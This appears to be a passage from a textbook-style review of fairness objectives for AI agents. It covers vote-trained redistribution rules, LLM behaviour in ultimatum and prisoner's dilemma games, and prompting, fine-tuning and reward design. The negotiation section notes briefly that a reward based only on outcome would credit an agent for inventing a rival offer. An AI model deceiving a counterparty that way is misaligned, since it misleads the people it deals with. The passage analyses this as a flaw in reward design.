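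A mixture reproduces human variety, so it is the best choice for simulating a market or training an agent to deal with different partners. It is hard to defend for an agent that makes decisions about real people. One user could get half the money and another with an identical claim could get nothing, because the program had assigned them different types.

A vote avoids that arbitrariness, but the result depends on what the voters have at stake. The dictators in the table vote to keep everything because the money would be theirs. Spectators might well vote for an equal split, so their votes seem a better source of numbers for an agent that allocates resources among others.

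### A redistribution rule trained on votes

People can also vote on the results of a rule, so that nobody has to write down a utility function. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind tried this in *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (2022). Their public goods game had four players, one of whom often started with more coins than the others, for example 10 against 4. In each round, the players chose how much to put into a common pool, which grew by 60 percent. A redistribution rule then divided the pool among them.

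The team compared its learned rule with three others, which correspond to the fairness ideals in the experiment by Cappelen and colleagues. If the rich player contributes 5 of 10 coins and each of the other three contributes all 4 of theirs, the pool grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Basis of each player's share | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal for everyone | 6.8 | 6.8 |
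| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of own coins contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

To train the new rule, Koster and colleagues first recorded how people played and voted under different rules. They trained simulated players on these records to imitate people's contributions and votes. They then used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to divide the pool, with the simulated players' votes as the reward. Finally, new groups of people played under the learned rule and one of its rivals, and voted for the one they preferred.

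The learned rule got roughly 66 percent of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 61 percent against the libertarian rule and 57 percent against the liberal egalitarian rule. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it rewarded players for the fraction of their coins they contributed, but it gave almost nothing back to those who contributed less than about half. This discouraged free riding and reduced the inequality the players had started with.

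The method doesn't require estimating $\alpha$ and $\beta$, can find a rule that nobody had thought to write down, and tests that rule on the people it affects. But a vote measures popularity, and players may vote for whichever rule pays them more. When three of the four players are poorer than the fourth, a rule can win 75 percent of the votes by favouring them at the fourth player's expense. Koster and colleagues recognised this danger, which they called a tyranny of the majority. One remedy would be to give the votes of disadvantaged minorities more weight, but the programmer would then need a view of fairness to set the weights.

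Even in the narrowest win, 57 percent, more than two voters in five preferred the liberal egalitarian rule. The players were recruited online for a simple game with visible starting amounts and contributions, and the simulated voters could predict only people like those in the records. A rule trained this way could fail with voters from a society where people expect something different from a common pool. The programmer would have to collect new votes there, just as an economist would have to estimate new parameters.

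## Fairness objectives in language-model agents

A language model learns to continue text from a vast amount of human writing, which includes many descriptions of fair and unfair behaviour, and its makers then train it further to act as a helpful assistant. It therefore has habits of sharing and cooperating before anybody adds a fairness term. These habits might save a developer the work of collecting votes and estimating parameters, but they differ so much between models that the developer has to measure them in each one.

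### Play without a fairness objective

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) compared how the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o and 112 people from an earlier experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger played three games. These were a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first, a trust game with a single yes-or-no investment, and an ultimatum game in which the proposer chooses between an equal split of 100 points and one unequal split. If the responder refused, each player got 10 points. Each game had six versions with different payoffs. Lu and colleagues also tested two smaller OpenAI reasoning models, o3-mini (January 2025) and o4-mini (April 2025).

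| Choice (percent) | People | GPT-4o | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates when moving first | 30 | 97 | 1 | 2 |
| Cooperates after the other cooperated | 31 | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperates after the other defected | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Invests in the trust game | 44 | 97 | 0 | 1 |
| Shares the proceeds | 33 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| Proposes the equal split | 51 | 96 | 2 | 1 |
| Accepts the unequal split | 91 | 92 | 100 | 100 |

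GPT-4o was far more cooperative than people, and the two reasoning models played almost exactly like the selfish players in the theory. GPT-4o also responded weakly to changes in the payoffs. The proportion of people who returned cooperation ranged from 15 to 50 percent across the six versions of the prisoner's dilemma, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 90 and 100 percent. It responded most clearly in the ultimatum game, where it accepted offers of 20 or more at least 96 percent of the time but accepted an offer of 15, which was worth just 5 points more than refusing, only 54 percent of the time.

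Lu and colleagues then fitted a utility function with the two Fehr-Schmidt weights to these choices. They estimated an envy parameter of 0.04 and a guilt parameter of 0.61 for GPT-4o, against 0.16 and 0.24 for the people. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a second mover whose partner has cooperated gets 45 by cooperating, or 90 by defecting and leaving the partner with 10. If β is the guilt parameter, defecting has a utility of 90 − 80β, which is about 41 for GPT-4o and 71 for the people. Cooperating has a utility of 45, so the estimates favour cooperation for GPT-4o and defection for the people.

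Other models gave away more than half of the money. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to propose how to split stakes of $10 to $10,000 in the ultimatum game. The model sometimes played for itself and sometimes advised a person, and its opponent was either a person or another AI.

| Model | Year of release | Average offer (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 2025 | 7.5 |
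| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 23.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32B version | 2025 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 44.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 62.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2024 | 67.9 |

No permitted values of envy and guilt can produce an offer above half. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful and polite has made them too generous. The smallest models may also have misunderstood the game.

Llama 3.3 offered 44 percent on average, which is similar to human offers, but its offers varied widely between settings. At a stake of ten dollars, the fitted offer was 92 percent when the model played for itself against another AI and 20 percent when it advised a person. An agent's generosity with its own imaginary money is therefore a poor guide to how it will spend a client's money.

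Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, repeated the high-stakes ultimatum experiment by Andersen and colleagues with ten models released between 2023 and 2025, and added a dictator game. They queried each model 150 times in every condition. Five models offered more as proposers than they gave as dictators, as people do: GPT-3.5 Turbo (except at the largest stake), GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The other five, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi K1.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave more as dictators. Fear of refusal can only raise an offer, so these five were not responding sensibly to the possibility of refusal. Newer models were not reliably better, since Sonnet 4.5 gave more as a dictator even though it came out more than two years after GPT-3.5 Turbo.

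Stakes had no consistent effect either. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro steadily offered a smaller share as the stake grew from 20 to 200,000 rupees, and its offers were much lower than those of the people in the original experiment. In Araujo and Uhlig's tests, four of the six models offered less at higher stakes, Gemma 3 offered more, and GPT-5 mini's offers hardly changed. Testing a model at low stakes therefore reveals little about how generous it would be at high stakes.

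### Why fitted weights are not the model's objective

Lu and colleagues call their estimates "pseudo-true values", numbers that make the observed choices look reasonable if the assumed formula is correct. An estimated guilt parameter of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o contains a guilt term or is trying to maximise anything.

The formula often does not distinguish between explanations of the same behaviour. In all six of the study's prisoner's dilemmas and all six of its trust games, a second mover with a guilt parameter above about 0.56 scores higher under the formula by returning cooperation. A parameter of 0.61, a parameter of 0.9 and a fixed habit of returning favours therefore predict the same choices in these games, apart from random errors. Their predictions would differ in a game where returning cooperation cost much more and narrowed the payoff gap only slightly, because an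 agent with the habit would cooperate at almost any cost to its own payoff.

Changing the wording of the instructions can affect a model's choices more than changing the payoffs. The figures in the table above come from instructions that Lu and colleagues had adapted for a machine. When they gave GPT-4o the original instructions written for people, it cooperated after a defection 95 percent of the time instead of 2 percent. In one version of the game, this means accepting 10 points while the partner gets 90, when defecting would give both players 30. Cooperating is worth 10 − 80α and defecting is worth 30, so the envy parameter α would have to be below −0.25 for cooperating to be the better choice. With the same points at stake, the model's choices seem to fit a dislike of being behind under the adapted instructions and a preference for it under the original ones.

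Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied this kind of instability more directly. They measured attitudes to risk rather than fairness, but the method would work for either. A language model gives a score to every word or word fragment that could come next, then picks one at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. If the possible answers are A and B, with scores $u_A$ and $u_B$, the odds are

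$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{(u_A - u_B)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$, called the temperature, sets how random the choice is. This has the same form as the logit model that economists fit to human choices. The difference is that an economist must estimate a person's utilities from what the person chose, whereas anyone with access to an open model can read the scores directly.

A score also reflects an option's position on the page. Buchanan and Foster removed this effect by showing every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A scores 3 higher than B when A is the safer investment and 1 lower when B is. The preference for the safer investment is half the difference between 3 and −1, which is 2. The remaining 1 of A's lead in the first case comes from being labelled A.

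The twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested in June 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, were all averse to risk and ranked investments fairly consistently. But adding a third, clearly worse investment often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the first two to the other. This seldom reversed a ranking unless the model was close to indifferent. A fairness weight matters most in those close cases, such as an ultimatum offer just above or below the lowest acceptable share. People's choices also shift when an experimenter adds options, as in the dictator game with taking, but there the new option changed what counted as appropriate, which a clearly worse investment does not do.

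The best evidence against reading a fitted weight as an objective comes from measuring the same models in two ways. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, gave three recent open models, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B, a set of 15 tests in which they chose between allocations. Ten were established tests from research on people. The models then played three social dilemmas: a public goods game, a game in which too few contributions risk a shared loss, and a game about a resource that can run out. Abels and colleagues fitted one utility function to both sets of choices:

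$$U = m\left[(1-a)\,X + a\,Y\right] - q\,|X - Y| + v\,E$$

Here $X$ is the model's own payoff, $Y$ is its partner's and $E$ is an environmental outcome that the game reports separately. The weight $a$ is the share of concern for money that goes to the partner, $q$ is the dislike of gaps in either direction, and $m$ and $v$ are the weights on money and the environment. The fit also allowed for random errors, short-sighted planning and a tendency to repeat the previous action.

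In the allocation tests, all three models put roughly equal weight on their own payoff and the partner's, but in all three dilemmas the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero. Dislike of payoff gaps was near zero in both the tests and the dilemmas. The partner followed a fixed rule that the prompt disclosed, so uncertainty about the partner doesn't explain the change. The allocation tests also gave misleading predictions for the final round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. The models earned more for themselves than the fitted preferences implied, most clearly Muse and Qwen in the public goods game.

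Weights fitted in one dilemma still helped to predict play in the others, so the models' choices weren't random. To predict how an agent will treat a partner in a shared project, a developer should test the agent in a similar task. Blanco and colleagues' results suggest the same for people.

### Telling a model to be fair

The easiest way to give a language model an objective is to describe it in the prompt. Lu and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o. Without giving it a formula, they told it either to be purely self-interested or to balance self-interest against what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

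The selfish instruction reduced cooperation by first movers from 97 to 66 percent. As a second mover, the model still cooperated every time the first mover did, and its cooperation after a defection rose from 2 to 34 percent, even though cooperating then benefits only the defector. The moral instruction left play in the prisoner's dilemma almost unchanged. In the ultimatum game, it made the model refuse offers of 20 or less nearly every time, although the instruction did not mention punishment.

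Abels and colleagues had more success with newer models and more detailed instructions. They wrote 24 descriptions of what an agent should care about, varying the importance of its own payoff, the partner's payoff, equality and the environment, and then estimated the weights from the models' choices. The correlation between intended and estimated weights ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the three dilemmas. For models told to care only about reducing payoff gaps, the average estimated weight on that goal was 0.98, against a target of 1.

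Compromises were harder to convey in a prompt. Descriptions that gave money a third of the total weight produced nearly the same estimate as those that gave it half (0.47 and 0.48). The results also depended on the game. An instruction to care only about the environment gave an average estimated weight of 0.99 in the game with a shared loss and 0.42 in the game with a resource that can run out. Most useful fairness objectives are compromises between one's own payoff and something else, so prompts are least precise for the objectives developers are most likely to need.

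Researchers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.3 70B. One method trains a probe, a simple classifier that finds the pattern of activity associated with a trait such as altruism, and strengthens that pattern. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into features a person can label. Both methods often changed behaviour more than a basic instruction did, but the advantage shrank when the prompt included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning.

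Fan and colleagues measured altruism by asking the model to accept or reject ultimatum offers. Altruistic and selfish responders both accept every positive offer, so a rise in acceptances could mean that steering had made the model either more altruistic or more selfish. Having the model divide money in a dictator game would distinguish the two.

### Training on solved games

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, by training it further on chosen examples. Lu and colleagues turned a utility function into training examples for GPT-4o in five steps:

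1. They chose a utility function for the agent to follow.
2. They generated prisoner's dilemmas with random payoffs between 0 and 100.
3. They calculated the best strategy for each one, assuming that other players cooperate as often as the people in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment.
4. They selected 400 games per agent, mostly ones in which other kinds of player, such as altruists or people averse to inequality, would choose differently.
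5. They wrote out the calculation for each game as a model answer and trained GPT-4o to reproduce it.

The utility function never acts as a reward in this process. It determines the right answers, and the model learns to imitate them.

One agent learned from a purely self-interested function. The other learned from a universalising utility, which Alger and the economist Jörgen Weibull proposed in 2013 and which takes its inspiration from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. If $\pi(s, t)$ is the average payoff from using strategy $s$ against someone who uses strategy $t$, the utility is

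$$U(s) = (1-\kappa)\,\pi(s,\hat t) + \kappa\,\pi(s,s)$$

where $\hat t$ is how the player expects others to behave. The second term is what the player would earn if the other person did the same. The weight $\kappa$ is 0 for a selfish player, and Lu and colleagues set it to 0.5.

To compute this reward, an agent needs the rules of the game, its own payoffs and a guess about how others play, but not the other player's payoffs. It also needs a way to imagine the other player copying it, which is easy when the two may swap roles but much less clear for a landlord and a tenant.

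The table applies the formula to the version of the prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 45, mutual defection gives each player 15, and a lone defector gets 90 while the cooperator gets 10. Each player is equally likely to move first or second.

| Strategy | Expected payoff against people | Payoff if the other copies it | Utility at κ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 31.5 | 15 | 23.3 |
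| Cooperate first, and return cooperation | 22.4 | 45 | 33.7 |
| Cooperate first, and always defect second | 29.8 | 50 | 39.9 |
| Defect first, and cooperate only after a defection | 29.8 | 50 | 39.9 |

Strategies in which one player exploits the other have the highest utility. A lone defector and a lone cooperator earn 100 between them, compared with 90 for two cooperators, so a player who is equally likely to be the defector or the cooperator expects 50 instead of 45. If mutual cooperation gives each player 65 and mutual defection gives each 25, returning cooperation becomes the best strategy. So the universalising part, which concerns what everyone should do, rewards a large total regardless of how the players share it.

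The trained agent partly followed this logic. It returned cooperation only 32 percent of the time in the version with a payoff of 45, but always did in the other five versions. An agent trained without a description of its identity went further and consistently chose the strategy in the last row of the table.

Training was less successful in games the agents hadn't practised. Lu and colleagues point out that a player with universalising preferences would propose the unequal split in the ultimatum game and accept any offer. Their universalising agent always proposed the equal split. It predicted that hardly anyone would accept 15 points out of 100, which would justify its proposal. But it also refused that offer itself 98 percent of the time, even though refusing earned it only 10 points. The self-interested agent refused the same offer every time. Both agents behaved more like people who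 dislike unfair offers than like players following the functions the agents had learned from.

The self-interested agent also made a mistake in the game it had practised. It always cooperated when moving first, although by its own predictions it would have earned more by defecting. Lu and colleagues think their selection of games may be responsible. To distinguish this agent from other types, they had included many games in which the first mover earns more by cooperating. The agent apparently learned that cooperating first is usually right, but not how to work out when it is.

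| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Universalising weight (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Self-interested agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested agent, estimate | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Universalising agent, target | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Universalising agent, estimate | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Unusually, the developers know what these estimates should be. Estimated guilt fell in both agents but didn't reach zero. Either the agents kept some of GPT-4o's original habits, or the method gives a positive estimate even when there is no guilt. The choices in these games aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

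Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the targets. A developer can evidently train a model to apply a simple formula to the kind of choice it practised, but getting it to apply the same formula to other kinds of choice is harder.

### From games to cars and prices

Lu and colleagues tested this with two tasks that did not resemble the training examples. In the first, the agents answered questions from a 2016 study of self-driving cars by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan. In the study's scenario, a car must kill either its passengers or a larger number of pedestrians. Respondents rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to buy a car that saves the most lives.

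| Other passenger | People (approximate) | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Universalising agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A family member | 27 | 66 | 20 | 66 |
| A co-worker | 37 | 71 | 88 | 67 |

Lu and colleagues read the third column as self-interest and the last as a rule applied equally to everyone. The self-interest reading is doubtful. The respondent is also in the car, so a self-interested buyer would want one that protects its passengers, whoever else is inside. But the self-interested agent rated its willingness to buy that car at 0 when riding with a family member and about 1 when riding with a co-worker. The equal-rule reading is plausible, although the untrained model's answers were already fairly steady.

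In the second task, two agents ran competing firms and set prices for 300 rounds. Both firms would charge 1.47 if each maximised its own profit in a single round given the other's price, and 1.93 if they acted as one monopolist. One prompt stressed long-run profit, and the other included a note that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table shows average prices over the last 20 rounds of three runs.

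| Pair of agents | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt stressing undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o agents | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Two self-interested agents | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Two universalising agents | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The universalising agents charged the least under both prompts, which is good for customers but inconsistent with their utility function. A firm maximising what it would earn if its rival charged the same price would choose the monopoly price. With $\kappa$ at 0.5, the two halves of the function balance at a price of about 1.71 in a single round, well above the competitive price. An agent that followed this function should therefore have been more inclined than a selfish one to keep prices high.

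GPT-4o may have set low prices because its original training taught it to generally associate morality with not overcharging. If so, the fine-tuning changed which learned behaviours the model showed without giving it the new objective. The example also repeats the problem of whom to include in the comparison, because the formula covers only the other firm copying the agent and leaves out the customers who pay the higher price.

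### Rewards for moral play

Reinforcement learning doesn't need solved examples, because the developer's code scores whatever the model does. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) used it to train a small open model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared a reward equal to the model's own payoff with two moral rewards. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward, named after ethical theories based on duties, was a penalty for defecting against a partner who had cooperated in the previous round. They also combined this penalty with the model's own payoff.

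Rabin's prisoner's dilemma illustrates what each reward encourages. Each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. This example assumes a penalty of 3.

| Reward | Partner cooperates in both rounds: cooperate, defect | Partner defects in both rounds: cooperate, defect |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 4, 6 | 0, 1 |
| Sum of payoffs | 8, 6 | 6, 2 |
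| Penalty only | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |
| Own payoff and penalty | 4, 3 | 0, 1 |

An agent rewarded with the sum cooperates whatever its partner does, so it would keep giving a constant defector 6 points a round and get nothing back. The penalty alone keeps the agent from betraying a cooperator but doesn't guide it against a defector. Adding the agent's own payoff to the penalty produces conditional cooperation. The penalty is also easy to compute, because the code only has to check two actions and doesn't need to measure the partner's payoff.

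Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model abandon a selfish strategy it had learned earlier, and that some of the strategies it learned carried over to other simple games with two actions. These games differ from the original mainly in their payoffs, which is a much smaller change than going from the prisoner's dilemma to setting prices. Someone also has to label the actions before a rule such as "don't defect on a cooperator" can be applied. In a conversation about a rental contract, it isn't obvious which sentence counts as a defection.

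### Rewards for negotiation

When an agent bargains for a client, a natural reward is the share of the available gain that it captures. If a buyer values a machine at $v$, the seller can supply it for $c$, and they agree on a price $p$, the buyer's agent gets

$$r = \frac{v - p}{v - c}$$

and nothing if the talks fail. With a value of 100 and a cost of 60, a price of 80 earns 0.5 and a price of 65 earns 0.875.

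This reward encourages an agent to risk losing the deal. Suppose that a seller always accepts an offer of 80 but accepts 65 only 60% of the time. The agent will insist on 65 because doing so earns an average reward of 0.525, slightly more than offering 80. The deal then fails 40% of the time, and the two sides lose the 40 points of value it would have created. The reward also does not depend on how the agent persuades the seller, so an invented rival offer earns as much as a true one.

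Models rewarded only for their own payoff can learn to be greedy, as those of Piche and colleagues did. Untrained agents can instead concede too much. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues in which language-model agents overpaid. Some reward for the client's own gain therefore seems necessary.

A developer can instead score an agreement against a reference that is fair and efficient, where efficient means that no other agreement would make one side better off without hurting the other. A common choice is the agreement with the highest product of the two sides' gains. For example, if a negotiation over price, delivery and warranty has four possible results and the product is highest when each side gains 7, that result is the reference.

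| Agreement | Agent's share of the joint gain | Agent's gain relative to the reference | Lower of the two sides' ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2) | 0.83 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| (7, 7) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (3, 9) | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The share of the joint gain is the same for (7, 7) and (5, 5), so an agent with that reward has no reason to look for terms that benefit both sides. Dividing the agent's gain by its gain in the reference agreement fixes this problem but still ranks the lopsided deal highest. Capping that ratio at 1 would only make the agent indifferent between the lopsided deal and the fair one. The reward in the last column is the lower of the two sides' ratios, each calculated as that side's gain divided by its gain in the reference agreement. It is the only one of the three rewards that ranks the fair and efficient agreement highest, and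 it penalises both greed and giving too much away.

To find the reference, the developer must know what both sides really gain and what each would get if the talks failed. That is easy in a simulated negotiation, where the developer wrote the payoffs, and the trained agent can then bargain with real people without computing the reward again. But the simulated cases have to resemble the real ones. An agent trained with this reward would also turn down an honest advantage that its client might be entitled to, so the reward is better suited to a marketplace that serves both sides than to an agent that represents only one.

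### Textbook games and other settings

Most of this evidence comes from games that economists have written about for decades. A model's training data probably includes many descriptions of the ultimatum game and the finding that people tend to offer 40 to 50 percent of the money. A model that offers half could therefore be reproducing the literature, and its offer may not show how it would divide anything else.

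Araujo and Uhlig read the explanations that their models gave for each offer and concluded that copying published results played little or no role. Offers of 7 or 68 percent support this conclusion, since no summary of the human experiments would suggest either figure. But a model's explanation is weak evidence of what produced its answer. Polachek and colleagues print examples of DeepSeek-R1 drawing on material from its training as it reasons about an offer.

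Memory matters less if the behaviour carries over to unfamiliar cases, but it has often failed to do so. Lu and colleagues cite work by Gao and colleagues on a less famous game, in which players request between 11 and 20 units of money. Language models played it very differently from people, and neither better prompts nor fine-tuning produced human-like play that generalised. The models that Abels and colleagues tested valued their partner's payoff as much as their own in the allocation tests, but gave it almost no weight in the dilemmas. Even those dilemmas were versions of well-known games, although Abels and colleagues varied the payoffs, the number of rounds and the partner's behaviour across 500 scenarios for each dilemma.

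A high score on textbook games is therefore weak evidence of fairness in other settings, though a low score is a good reason for concern. A better test would use a case in which the familiar answer is wrong, such as the chip game of Kagel, Kim and Moser, where splitting the chips equally gave the players unequal amounts of money. A tester could rewrite that game as two departments sharing 100 hours on a machine that is three times as productive for one of them, and instruct the agent to equalise what the departments produce. The less productive department should get 75 hours, but an agent that has only learned that an equal split is fair would assign 50 to each.
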